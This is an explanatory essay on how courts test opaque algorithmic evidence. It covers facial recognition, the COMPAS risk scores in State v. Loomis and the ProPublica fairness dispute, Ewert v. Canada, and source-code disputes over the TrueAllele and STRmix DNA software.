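# Can courts act as a check on AI system outputs they cannot inspect?

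## How courts test a result they cannot look inside

Courts have long decided cases using results that no judge could have produced alone, such as blood tests and ballistics reports. More of these results now come from computer programs that match a face on a video to a photograph in a database, estimate the chance that a defendant will be arrested again, or report a shortfall in a shop's accounts. Some of these programs are opaque systems, meaning that a court cannot follow how they get from input to output because the process is secret, too complex to explain, or beyond the court's expertise. The court can seek inspection, in which the court, a party or an expert directly examines the system's code, data, model or logs. Without inspection, the court has to judge the result from outside, mostly by asking how often the system has been right before.

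In a hypothetical US federal case, a prosecutor wants to prove that the man on a shop's security video is the defendant. A facial-recognition program compared the video with a police database and returned the defendant's photograph with a score of 93 out of 100. The company that sells the program will not show anyone its source code. The technician who ran the search can operate the program but knows little else about it. The judge does not know whether a score of 93 means that the program is right 93 times in 100, whether it works as well on grainy video as on passport photographs, or whether it is less accurate for people who look like the defendant. The judge must still decide whether to let the jury hear the score.

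### Why the court cannot see in

Access to the code would solve only part of this problem. *What's happening inside the black box?* (2016) describes a typology of opacity that the researcher Jenna Burrell published that year. Burrell objected that people conflated secrecy, a lack of technical knowledge, and complexity that even experts cannot understand.

Makers and users keep a system secret mainly because competitors might copy it and because people who knew how it worked might tailor their inputs to get a better score. The essay treats secrecy as the easiest form of opacity to undo, at least in principle, because people choose it. A court can address it directly by ordering disclosure.

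Disclosure does not help a judge who cannot read code. Burrell's suggested remedies include journalists who specialise in explaining such systems, and the essay adds programming lessons in schools, but neither would help in time for a trial. The court relies instead on an expert witness, whom a party hires or the judge appoints.

Complex systems are especially hard to inspect. Large teams often patch software together from older software, and the result can confuse even the people who maintain it. Machine-learning systems are harder still to understand because they work out their own rules from examples. In a neural network, the most common design, those rules are numerical weights spread over many layers rather than lines of code. Baker and Hobart (2025), in *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of the Federal Judicial Center's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence,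 Fourth Edition*, imagine such a network predicting whether a defendant will return to prison. The judge and lawyers might not know how much race, past convictions, or the letter "S" in the defendant's name affected the prediction.

Disclosure orders and expert readings of the code don't reliably show how a system reached its result, but a court can still obtain a validation study, which estimates how often the system errs by testing it on cases with known answers. Engineers also have partial methods for explaining single outputs, such as finding which changes to the input would have changed the result. Baker and Hobart describe these methods as improving, but add that more detailed and layered systems tend to be both more accurate and harder to explain. The explanations also need checking, since they may not reflect how the system arrived at its output.

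The facial-recognition program in the example is probably opaque in all three ways. A defence lawyer could win access to the source code after a long fight, hire an engineer to read it, and still learn almost nothing about why the program returned this photograph.

### What the court is using the result for

How much a judge can demand depends on why the number is in court. In the example, the judge acts as a gatekeeper, deciding under the formal rules of evidence whether the number is reliable enough for the jury to hear.

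Many US courts consult a risk score, a statistical estimate of the chance that a person will miss court or be arrested again, when they set bail or pass sentence. Federal Rule of Evidence 1101 exempts bail and sentencing hearings from nearly all the evidence rules, so the tests described below do not automatically apply there. A defendant who objects to the score must rely mainly on the Constitution, especially due process, the right to a fair procedure. Oddly, the reliability tests drop away when a judge may act on the output directly, although they are strictest when a jury will hear it alongside other evidence.

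In a third kind of case, someone sues the maker or user of an AI system over what the system did. Baker and Hobart give the example of a patient who sues a doctor over a diagnosis made with AI imaging. The person suing normally has the burden of proof, which means they must prove a disputed fact and lose on that point if they fail. Opacity then helps the defendant, because the patient has to show what went wrong while the defendant may hold all the records of how the system behaved.

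### Frye, Daubert and Rule 702

American courts have two main tests for scientific evidence. The older one, which some states still use, comes from *Frye v. United States*, a 1923 decision about an early lie detector. Under Frye, the judge asks whether the method is generally accepted in its field. This spares judges from assessing the science themselves, but someone has to define the field. For a face-matching program, the field could consist of the engineers who build such programs, the police who use them, or the statisticians who study their errors, and these groups may disagree.

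In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court gave federal judges a more active part in screening expert evidence. The judge considers whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it errs, whether standards control its use, and how widely scientists in the field accept it. These factors are a guide, and a method need not satisfy all of them.

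Baker and Hobart apply the list to AI and find problems at each step. Testing needs a known right answer, which is much harder to establish for a forecast of reoffending than for the presence of a tumour, partly because prison may itself change what the person does later. Peer review is difficult to take seriously if the reviewers cannot see the algorithm, its weights and its data. Some kind of access does matter. Baker and Hobart recount how outside researchers examined a Stanford program that diagnosed tuberculosis from chest X-rays and found that it raised its score when the image came from a portable machine, which hospitals use on sicker patients. The correlation was real but had nothing to do with signs of disease in the lungs.

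Error rates can also mislead when they come from a different kind of search. Baker and Hobart note that the FBI reported a match rate of 86 per cent for its own facial-recognition program in searches with at least fifty candidate photographs drawn from state licence databases. The jury in the example could learn little from that figure about a search that put forward one man. Standards were largely voluntary when the guide appeared, and general acceptance of the technology does not amount to acceptance of one company's product.

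Federal Rule of Evidence 702 turns this approach into a rule for expert testimony. The side offering the expert must show that

- the expert's specialised knowledge will help the jury or judge;
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- reliable principles and methods produced it;
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

The last three conditions date from 2000, but many federal judges did not treat them as conditions for letting an expert testify. Daniel Capra, the reporter to the committee that drafts the evidence rules, describes this practice in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024). Judges would call a thin factual basis or a misapplied method a question of "weight", let the jury hear the expert, and leave the other side to attack the testimony. Since 1 December 2023 the rule has explicitly required the party offering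 the expert to show the court that each condition is "more likely than not" met.

The amendment matters for opaque systems because a judge who cannot tell whether the face-matching program is reliable may no longer leave that question to the jury. The doubt counts against the prosecutor, who wants to use the output. But under the amendment's official note, the judge does not have to make a finding of reliability if nobody objects, so a defence lawyer who fails to challenge the program may lose this protection.

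The amendment is also meant to keep experts from claiming more than their method supports. The note advises judges to obtain an estimate of the method's error rate where possible, and tells forensic experts to avoid claims of absolute certainty where a method is subjective. Capra had wanted an express ban on overstatement, but the Justice Department opposed it and other committee members feared endless disputes over wording, so the committee settled for the milder text.

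### The lower bar for a machine's output

All of this assumes that an expert testifies, but the prosecutor in the example could instead call the technician, who would testify only to having run the search. Furman (2026) concedes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that Rule 702 does not clearly apply to AI output introduced this way. The committee has drafted a new Rule 707 to cover such output, but it is not in force.

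A party offering the output must still authenticate it, which means proving that it is what the party says it is. Rule 901(b)(9) allows a party to authenticate the product of a "process or system" by describing the process and showing that it gives an accurate result. The standard of proof is low. The judge needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the item authentic, even if the judge is not personally persuaded.

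The rule thus mixes two questions, whether the printout is genuine and whether it is accurate. A *Texas Law Review* essay, *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, found nineteen federal opinions between January 2020 and April 2026 that dealt with the rule. The party offering the evidence had relied on the rule in only two of them. Some judges did press for evidence of accuracy. One in Mississippi refused to treat data from a UPS truck as self-authenticating because the accompanying certificates did not address whether the tracking system was accurate. Nineteen written opinions are a small sample, and they leave out evidence that nobody contested, but they suggest that the rule offers some check on machines, though an uneven one. A technician's assurance that the photograph came from the program should not be enough to show that the program picked the right man.

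### What a party can demand

The defence usually gets the information it needs to challenge an output through discovery (called disclosure in English courts), the pre-trial process by which one side can make the other hand over documents, data or access. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26 governs discovery in civil suits. In criminal cases, Federal Rule of Criminal Procedure 16 lets a defendant inspect data that the government holds if, among other grounds, it is material to the defence. Lawyers can argue that this covers design documents and the data used to train and test a model. But the vendor, not the government, often holds the source code, and the defence may then need to subpoena the vendor.

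Baker and Hobart point out that many AI systems change as they take in new data. If the company has updated the program since the search, examining today's version may reveal little about the version that matched the defendant's face.

The company will probably argue that its code is a trade secret, valuable because competitors do not have it, and that the court should not force its disclosure. Baker and Hobart are sceptical of such claims when they are used to keep material even from the judge. Courts can issue a protective order, which lets named people see confidential material and forbids them to share it, and can punish a breach as contempt. Judges already handle classified documents in a similar way, sometimes with security-cleared lawyers. If the party relying on the output still refuses to disclose what matters, Baker and Hobart would generally have the court exclude the output. Idaho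 law goes further for pretrial risk tools, barring their builders and users from invoking trade secrecy to block discovery in a criminal case.

Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that people who make decisions with a system can also use worries about copying and gaming to hide self-serving behaviour. They also argue that much less secrecy is justifiable than people commonly assume when disclosure can be partial, staged or made through an intermediary. This seems right for code and test records, which a few people can read under a protective order. The threat of excluding evidence is weaker when the system's maker is the defendant, since it may want the evidence excluded. In that case, the court has to compel disclosure and penalise refusal.

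Cross-examination is the traditional way to expose an unreliable witness at trial. A lawyer questions the witness under oath about what they saw, what they assumed, whether they have told the story differently before and what they stand to gain, while the jury watches. A program cannot be put under oath and has no memory of the search for a lawyer to probe. Running it again produces another output. Even if a chatbot can discuss its own answers, someone would have to establish separately whether what it says about them is accurate. The opposing lawyer can instead question the engineers, call a rival expert, or show that the program has given contradictory outputs for similar inputs. Furman lists several of these substitutes but still treats the lack of cross-examination as a concern.

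A judge who distrusts both sides' experts can appoint another under Federal Rule of Evidence 706, and the parties may cross-examine that expert. Appellate judges work from the trial record, so they will have little to review if nobody at trial asked for the error rate. They usually overturn a ruling on expert evidence only for an abuse of discretion.

### Trusting the machine too much or too little

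These procedures also depend on how people react to a machine's result. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated result with too little checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. Baker and Hobart worry that jurors may assume AI evidence has scientific authority. Furman's committee suggests that judges consider warning jurors not to presume a result is reliable just because a machine produced it.

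The opposite habit, which psychologists call algorithm aversion, is to discount a result because it came from a machine, often after seeing the machine make a mistake. A judge with this habit may disregard a risk score that is more accurate than the judge's own guess. Neither habit is easy to spot in a single case. A judge who agrees with a score may have reached the same view independently, and one who rejects it may have information about the defendant that the program lacked. Warning jurors about automation bias might correct it in some but lead others to ignore a sound result.

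## The COMPAS risk score at sentencing: State v. Loomis

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, believed Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, and charged him with five offences. Loomis denied taking part and said he had driven the car only afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the others, but the plea agreement let the judge consider them at sentencing.

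The judge ordered a background report on Loomis, which included the output of COMPAS, a risk-scoring program that Northpointe (now Equivant) had designed for corrections staff. A bar chart showed high scores, on scales of one to ten, for his risk of reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and reoffending violently. The report cautioned that risk scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone should go to prison, but the prosecutor urged the judge to consider them anyway. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under earlier supervision and the risk tools, and called him "extremely high risk to re-offend". The two sentences added up to six years in prison and five more under supervision.

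Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. Northpointe treated its formula as a trade secret and would not reveal how the program weighed each factor, so Loomis could not check the calculation. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that the judge did not even know whether the program had compared Loomis with people in Wisconsin, New York or California. The judge responded that the sentence would have been exactly the same without the scores.

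### Why the court thought he had seen enough

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's three due process arguments. He argued that using the secret COMPAS score at sentencing denied him a sentence based on accurate information, relied on statistics about a group, and counted his sex against him.

Loomis based his accuracy argument on *Gardner v. Florida*, a 1977 case in which a judge had passed a death sentence partly on information that the lawyers never saw. The US Supreme Court found a denial of due process, and a Wisconsin appeal court later applied the same principle to lesser sentences. Loomis argued that the undisclosed weights in COMPAS were also hidden information.

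The Wisconsin justices disagreed, because Loomis had the same document as the sentencing judge. He could see his scores and 21 questions and answers about his past, including his number of arrests (12), and could point out any mistakes. Northpointe's published guide explained that the scores depended largely on criminal history. He could also use other evidence to argue that the scores were too high. The court considered this chance to challenge the answers and the scores sufficient, even though the calculation stayed secret.

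Checking the inputs to a score can reveal only some of its errors. If a clerk had typed 12 arrests instead of 2, Loomis could have caught it. He could not have found a programming mistake or shown that the formula gave too much weight to old arrests. He also argued that COMPAS would fail the Daubert test, but the court did not address that argument because the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing.

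The court accepted that a score based on group statistics would raise due-process problems if it decided the sentence, but thought that considering the score alongside other facts gave the judge a fuller picture of the individual. The parties also disagreed about how the program used sex. Loomis believed that it treated being male as a risk factor, while the state said that it only compared men with men and women with women. The court did not resolve this disagreement. It held that taking sex into account made the predictions more accurate, and that Loomis had not proved that the judge relied on sex in sentencing him.

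Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but called the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS "a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how the program worked and got few answers. Northpointe had asked to file a brief on COMPAS's history and accuracy, but the court refused without comment. "The court needed all the help it could get," Abrahamson wrote. The court also did not discuss letting a defence expert examine the weights under a protective order.

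### Limits, and warnings without numbers

The court barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. Judges may consider a score when deciding whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision, as long as it is not the deciding factor. They may also use the scores to divert low-risk offenders from prison and to set the terms of probation. A judge who uses a score for any purpose must name other factors that independently support the sentence.

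These limits are hard to apply. A judge who finds that someone cannot be safely supervised in the community has usually decided on prison. Loomis's judge cited the scores when ruling out probation, but the state supreme court found no violation because it concluded that they had carried "little or no weight". Loomis's lawyer had conceded that he would not have challenged the sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately to stress that judges may "consider" a score but not "rely" on it. An appeal court has little besides the judge's own account from which to determine whether the judge considered the score or relied on it.

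The court also required written warnings in every presentence report that includes a COMPAS score:

- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how the program weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores use group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as higher risk.
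- The program compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections staff to use, not for sentencing.

Even a judge who takes the warnings seriously cannot tell whether to treat a score of 8 as a 7, treat it as a 4 or disregard it, because none of the warnings includes an error rate. The court cited studies from New York, California and Florida that offered some figures, but said it was in no position to evaluate their reliability. That left the problem to trial judges who were no better placed to solve it.

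The warnings may not work even if they include accuracy figures. *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested them on 878 Americans with jury experience, using fifty past cases with known outcomes. According to Max Planck Law's summary of the experiment, the warnings changed people's estimates of the risk and their confidence, but not their bail decisions. Telling them that the machine's accuracy was low made almost no difference. Adding feedback, rewards for correct answers and strong graphical warnings made people follow the advice less, but mainly in cases where it was closer to the truth. The participants were lay people making bail decisions in an experiment, and a judge passing sentence might react differently. Still, the court required the warnings without any evidence that they would help.

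### ProPublica, Northpointe and two kinds of fairness

The warning about minority offenders drew on a dispute that had begun seven weeks before the ruling. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) at the news organisation ProPublica tested the program without seeing its code. ProPublica used a public records request to get the scores of people whom officials in Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014. The journalists then matched the scores to criminal records to see who had been in trouble with the law again within two years. Their main error-rate table covered 7,214 defendants and treated a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending.

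Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45 per cent of black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23 per cent of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 48 per cent of white defendants had received a low score, compared with 28 per cent of black defendants.

Northpointe rejected the charge of racial bias, using a different definition of fairness. ProPublica's own table partly supports the company. Among defendants with medium or high scores, 63 per cent of black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants reoffended, so these scores indicated roughly the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups.

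All of these figures can be correct at once. In a hypothetical example, two groups have 100 people each, and 48 people in group A and 39 in group B will reoffend. A program rates each person as high or low risk. In both groups, 60 per cent of the people rated high risk reoffend, as do 30 per cent of those rated low risk.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High label, reoffends | 36 | 18 |
| High label, does not reoffend | 24 | 12 |
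| Low label, reoffends | 12 | 21 |
| Low label, does not reoffend | 28 | 49 |
| Non-reoffenders with a high label | 24 of 52 (46%) | 12 of 61 (20%) |
| Reoffenders with a low label | 12 of 48 (25%) | 21 of 39 (54%) |

The labels mean the same in both groups, but a person who would not reoffend is more than twice as likely to get a high-risk label in group A as in group B. Suppose the program's designers try to reduce this gap by moving 35 of group A's 60 high-risk people to the low label. They cannot tell who will reoffend, so they move 21 reoffenders and 14 others. Now 10 of the 52 people in group A who do not reoffend have a high label, or 19 per cent, about the same as in group B. But 44 per cent of the people with a low label in group A reoffend, compared with 30 per cent in group B, so the label no longer means the same in both groups.

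The conflict follows from how the rates are defined. If *p* is the share of a group that reoffends, *V* the share of high labels that prove correct, and *M* the share of reoffenders whom the program misses, then

false-alarm rate = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *V*) / *V*] × (1 − *M*).

If two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect program cannot have the same false-alarm rate, the same miss rate and the same share of correct high-risk labels for both. Someone has to choose which of these matters most. The measured reoffending rates may also be wrong, because these studies count arrests and charges rather than crimes. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, that group will appear to reoffend more.

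This makes it unclear which way, if at all, a judge who reads the Wisconsin warning should adjust a score. The false-alarm rates are a reason to discount a black defendant's high score, but the reoffending rates for each risk label are a reason to leave it alone.

### Working out the formula from outside

ProPublica could measure COMPAS's mistakes but not see what produced them. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to recover part of the formula. Northpointe's guide for practitioners printed an equation for the violence score as a sum of the defendant's age, age at first arrest, history of violence, work and education, and record of breaking conditions, each multiplied by a weight written only as "w".

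The researchers looked for the lowest score at each age in the Broward data. People with no record before the current arrest should have the lowest possible score for their age, so their scores would show the effect of age alone. The printed equation implies that these scores fall in a straight line as age rises, but the researchers found that the decline slowed. Each extra year lowered the raw violence score by about 0.2 up to about age 22, but by only about 0.025 after 48.

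The researchers argue that ProPublica wrongly assumed a straight-line relationship between age and the COMPAS score. They say this undermined its finding that black defendants were 45 per cent more likely than white defendants to get a higher score after adjusting for age, criminal record and other factors. Once the researchers removed their estimate of the age effect, the score did not necessarily depend on race. They acknowledge that this is a conjecture, because they had none of the questionnaire answers about work, education or drug use. Their argument also doesn't affect ProPublica's false-alarm rates, which are simple counts.

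Northpointe replied that the equation was meant as an informal description, not a technical one. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, found it hard to accept that a printed equation was informal. Northpointe's reply is also awkward for the Loomis ruling, because the court had used an earlier edition of the same guide to explain what went into the scores. Northpointe added that every agency using its tools already had full access to the variables, logic and scoring process. If that was true of Wisconsin's corrections department in 2016, the court could have asked the state for the information that Loomis wanted.

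The information Loomis sought was important. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, Stevenson and Slobogin (2018) estimated that age alone explained almost 60 per cent of the variation in the COMPAS violence score, far more than criminal history, sex or race did. Judges often treat youth as a reason for leniency, because young people are less to blame for acting on impulse, but youth also raises the risk score. A judge who sees only "high risk of violence" may take it as a sign of bad character and punish the defendant more for being young. Wisconsin's corrections department acknowledged that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and past failures under supervision would score medium or high for violence without ever having committed a violent offence.

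A young defendant could confirm that the report gave the right age without knowing that age was the main reason for the score. Not knowing how the inputs were weighted also weakens the argument that the score was only one factor among several. Loomis's judge said that the score "reinforced" what his record already suggested, but neither the judge nor Loomis could tell what the score was mostly based on. If it was mostly based on that record, the judge was counting the same facts twice, and if it was mostly based on age, it did little to confirm the judge's view of the record.

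### How well the scores predict

A secret formula might be tolerable if it predicted very well. Researchers usually measure this with the AUC ("area under the curve"). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended got a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting as half. For example, if two reoffenders scored 8 and 4 and two other people scored 6 and 2, the reoffender has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs (all but the 4 against the 6), so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1.

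A 2021 review by Desmarais and colleagues found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73 for six pretrial tools, including COMPAS. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, compare this with a review of nine sentencing tools, in which studies of more than 500 people found AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75. Given pairs in which only one person has the predicted outcome, a tool with an AUC of 0.64 ranks the wrong person as higher risk in 36 of every 100. Such a tool is much better than nothing, but a judge would be unwise to rely on it heavily.

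Studies of COMPAS have found different levels of accuracy. ProPublica's analysis of Broward County produced a figure of about 0.64, slightly below the 0.68 that Northpointe had reported in its own study using a closely related measure. Both fell short of the 0.70 that the company described as typical of satisfactory accuracy. California researchers reported in 2007 that they had no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners. In 2010, a fuller California study found that the general reoffending score reached 0.70 but the violence score did not. These differences are a good reason to test a tool where courts use it. Wisconsin had not finished doing so when Loomis's case reached the state's highest court.

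To know what a score of 8 means, a judge needs to know what share of people with that score go on to reoffend. Even a good AUC does not provide this figure, because it measures only how well a program ranks people by risk. A program could rank everyone correctly while greatly overstating every person's risk. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that very few validation studies report how well predicted risks match actual rates.

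Judges who sentence without risk scores are hardly transparent either, and they may predict reoffending no better than the software. The Wisconsin justices worried about decisions left to a judge's intuition. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* reports an experiment in which Dressel and Farid showed short descriptions of real defendants to 400 people recruited online. The participants' pooled predictions were right 62 per cent of the time, against 65 per cent for COMPAS. Neither was very accurate, though reading a short description is a simpler task than sentencing someone in court.

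Rudin and colleagues accept that judges are black boxes too, and think that deciding without data would be more biased and less consistent. But they point to simple published models that use little more than age and past crimes and predict about as well as complicated ones. A judge could work out the score from such a model by hand, and a defendant could see which fact to dispute. The weakness of human judgement is therefore a decent argument for using a risk score, but it gives courts little reason to use one whose workings are secret.

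### Ewert v. Canada

Two years after Loomis, the Supreme Court of Canada heard a challenge to doubtful risk tools and asked whether the people using them had checked that they worked. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, objected to five tools that the Correctional Service of Canada used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. Matychuk explains in *Eighteen Years of Inmate Litigation Culminates with Some Success* that the results could affect a prisoner's security level, parole hearings and chances of temporary release. Ewert argued that nobody had shown the tools to be accurate for Indigenous people.

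The prison service had known about the concern for years. The Yellowhead Institute's *Ewert v Canada* reports that officials closed Ewert's complaint in 2005 with a promise to review the tools. In 2007, a judge and an appeal court relied on that promised review when they dismissed his case. Later proceedings revealed that the service had never completed the research.

In 2018 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled 7–2 for Ewert. Canadian law requires the service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that its information about prisoners is accurate. The majority found that the service had breached this duty by failing to investigate its tools when there was enough reason to doubt them. The court did not find that the tools were biased. According to the court's *Case in Brief* (2018), prison authorities must show that the tools are effective for Indigenous prisoners.

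Loomis had no such statute to rely on and was challenging a sentence rather than a prison's record-keeping, but the gap in the evidence was much the same. The Wisconsin court required a warning to judges about the lack of a local validation study. Ewert won a declaration that the Canadian prison service had broken the law by failing to check its tools on the people they affected, which in practice meant that it had to test the tools or stop using them. The Canadian judges could reach that result without understanding any formula, because they only needed to ask the service for the research and see that it had not done it.

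## DNA-matching software and the fight over source code

Unlike the Canadian prison service, the makers of DNA-matching software have dozens of studies to show a judge. American courts have had to decide whether those studies are enough or whether a defendant may also examine the program's source code.

Police who swab a gun or a ski mask often collect DNA from several people. Analysts used to set the hardest of these mixtures aside as uninterpretable. Many laboratories now use probabilistic genotyping, in which a program calculates how well different combinations of people would explain the mixture. Most of the court fights involve either TrueAllele, from the Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics, or STRmix, which scientists in New Zealand and Australia developed.

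### Why a mixture needs software

A forensic laboratory examines a standard set of places in a person's DNA, called loci, where a short sequence repeats. The number of repeats varies between people, and each variant is called an allele. A person has at most two alleles at a locus, one from each parent, so a clean sample from one person shows one or two peaks per locus on the laboratory's chart. An analyst can compare these peaks with a suspect's alleles by eye.

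Three peaks mean that at least two people contributed, but they don't show which alleles came from whom. The contributors may also share alleles. If there is little DNA, the copying process can miss an allele (drop-out), or a stray fragment can add one (drop-in). Copying also leaves small false peaks beside the real ones. In *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, which Bove (2026) decided for a federal appeal court, the Pennsylvania police laboratory could not tell whether Anderson's DNA was on a gun. Cybergenetics ran the same data through TrueAllele and reported a figure of 11.5 trillion.

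TrueAllele and STRmix both model the DNA mixture. Each program proposes a pair of alleles and a share of the DNA for each contributor, calculates the peaks that would result, and compares them with the real ones. It repeats this many times with random changes and gives the most weight to the combinations that fit best. Because the changes are random, two runs on the same data give slightly different answers. The program then compares the weighted combinations with the suspect's profile.

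### The likelihood ratio

The result is a likelihood ratio. Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, give the usual formula:

LR = Pr(*E* | *Hp*) / Pr(*E* | *Hd*)

Here *E* is the laboratory's data, *Hp* is the prosecution's hypothesis that the defendant contributed to the mixture, and *Hd* is the defence's hypothesis that an unknown person contributed instead. A ratio above 1 supports the prosecution's hypothesis, and one below 1 supports the defence's.

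In a hypothetical case, everyone accepts that a gun's owner touched it. The owner has alleles 12 and 14 at one locus, the swab shows 12, 14 and 16, and the defendant has 14 and 16. If there were only two contributors and no drop-out or drop-in, the other person must have a 16 along with a 12, a 14 or a second 16. The program also calculates how probable the observed peak heights would be for each of these possible pairs.

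| Other person's alleles | Share of population | Probability of these peaks | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 and 16 | 0.04 | 0.6 | 0.024 |
| 12 and 16 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.004 |
| 16 and 16 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.002 |

If the defendant contributed, the probability of the peaks is 0.6. If an unknown person did, it is the sum of the last column, 0.03. The ratio is 0.6 / 0.03, or 20. Programs multiply the ratios for separate loci, so ten loci like this one would give 20 to the power of ten, about 10 trillion. Ratios the size of Anderson's 11.5 trillion are ordinary in this field.

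To get the odds that the defendant touched the gun, one has to multiply the ratio by the odds that the other evidence suggests. A ratio of 20 therefore does not mean that the defendant is 20 times more likely than not to have touched it, let alone to be guilty. ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence* makes this mistake in reporting a Bronx gun case where the ratio for one pistol was 156. It describes the DNA as 156 times more likely than not to contain that of the defendant, Kevin Johnson. If any of 10,000 people could equally well have left the DNA, a ratio of 156 raises the chance that it was Johnson's from 0.01 per cent to about 1.5 per cent. If the other evidence already put the chance at 50 per cent, the same ratio raises it to over 99 per cent. Even then, the jury would not know how or when his DNA got there.

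Judges also misstate what the likelihood ratio means. In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, defined it as the probability that a given person contributed DNA compared with the probability that someone else did, which swaps the data and the hypothesis. Judge Bove wrote that a "positive" ratio supports the presence of the target's DNA, but likelihood ratios are never negative, and only a ratio above 1 supports that conclusion. Neither error changed the outcome. The judges made these errors despite having full briefing and months to write, while a jury hears the number only once, from a witness.

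### The tests that satisfied the courts

In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of scientists advising the White House, judged the evidence for these programs good enough only for mixtures of up to three people in which the smallest contributor had supplied at least 20 per cent of the DNA. It also wanted groups unconnected with the developers to check whether the method was valid and whether the software carried it out correctly.

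STRmix's developers and users responded with a pooled test. *Internal validation of STRmix™* (2018) reports results for 2,825 mixtures from 31 laboratories. This went well beyond what PCAST had seen, but two of the program's developers were among the paper's many authors.

Federal prosecutors in Michigan accused Daniel Gissantaner of illegally having a gun. According to the Federal Judicial Center, analysis with the DNA-matching program STRmix attributed only 7 per cent of the DNA in the sample to him. The trial judge, Janet Neff, held a hearing and appointed her own experts, who disagreed about whether STRmix could handle this sample. She excluded the result. Duke Law's *Amicus brief in Gissander* (2020), about a brief that forensic evidence scholars filed in the appeal, explains that she focused on the state police laboratory's failure to properly validate the program for samples this complex.

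The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeal court, reversed Neff in *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021). It cited peer-reviewed studies, the program's wide acceptance, and the fact that scientists can measure STRmix's error rate by testing it on mixtures they have made. The court held that disputes about whether the testing was adequate were generally a matter for cross-examination, not a reason to exclude the evidence. Neff had asked whether anyone had shown that the program worked on a sample like this one, while the appeal court asked a broader question that was much easier for the prosecution to answer.

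New York, which uses the Frye test of general acceptance, reached a similar result for TrueAllele. In 2020 its highest court had ruled that a trial judge should have held a full hearing before admitting output from New York City's own DNA-matching program. The same court considered TrueAllele in *People v Wakefield*, where the trial judge had held such a hearing. Chief Judge DiFiore (2022) concluded that the judge could reasonably find that scientists generally accepted TrueAllele's approach. *The New York Court of Appeals Returns to Probabilistic Genotyping Software* (2022) examines six empirical studies behind the ruling. Mark Perlin, who co-founded Cybergenetics and wrote TrueAllele, was the lead author of several of the main studies of the program.

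Wakefield's lawyers had received about 1,500 pages of documents and also wanted the source code. The court held that they had no right to it, either for the hearing or to confront the witnesses at trial. A concurring opinion suggested that a judge could order access under a protective order in a future case (New York Appellate Digest, 2022).

### Pickett, and the courts that refused

A New Jersey appeal court had already ordered that kind of access. In April 2017 two police officers in Jersey City watched two men fire into a crowd, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. The officers arrested Corey Pickett and another man nearby, and police found a revolver and a ski mask along Pickett's route. TrueAllele linked Pickett to both items but did not link the other man to any of the samples.

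Perlin testified for two days about the program's reliability. Before cross-examining him, the defence asked for the source code and the records of how Cybergenetics had built and tested it. Perlin replied that the code ran to about 170,000 lines and that someone reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years. He offered to let a defence expert look at the code under video surveillance and take handwritten notes. The expert could not run the code and would face an automatic $1 million penalty for breaching the company's terms. The company later softened some terms but still allowed only handwritten notes.

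The trial judge refused the defence's request, and the appeal court overruled him. It held that a defendant who shows a particular need is entitled to the code, bug reports, change logs and design documents under a protective order. The trial judge must weigh whether the request has a rational basis (including what the defence's expert says about it), how specific it is, how to protect the company's property, and any other factors specific to the case. Pickett met the test largely because his expert, the software engineer Nathaniel Adams, had set out in 24 pages what he needed and why.

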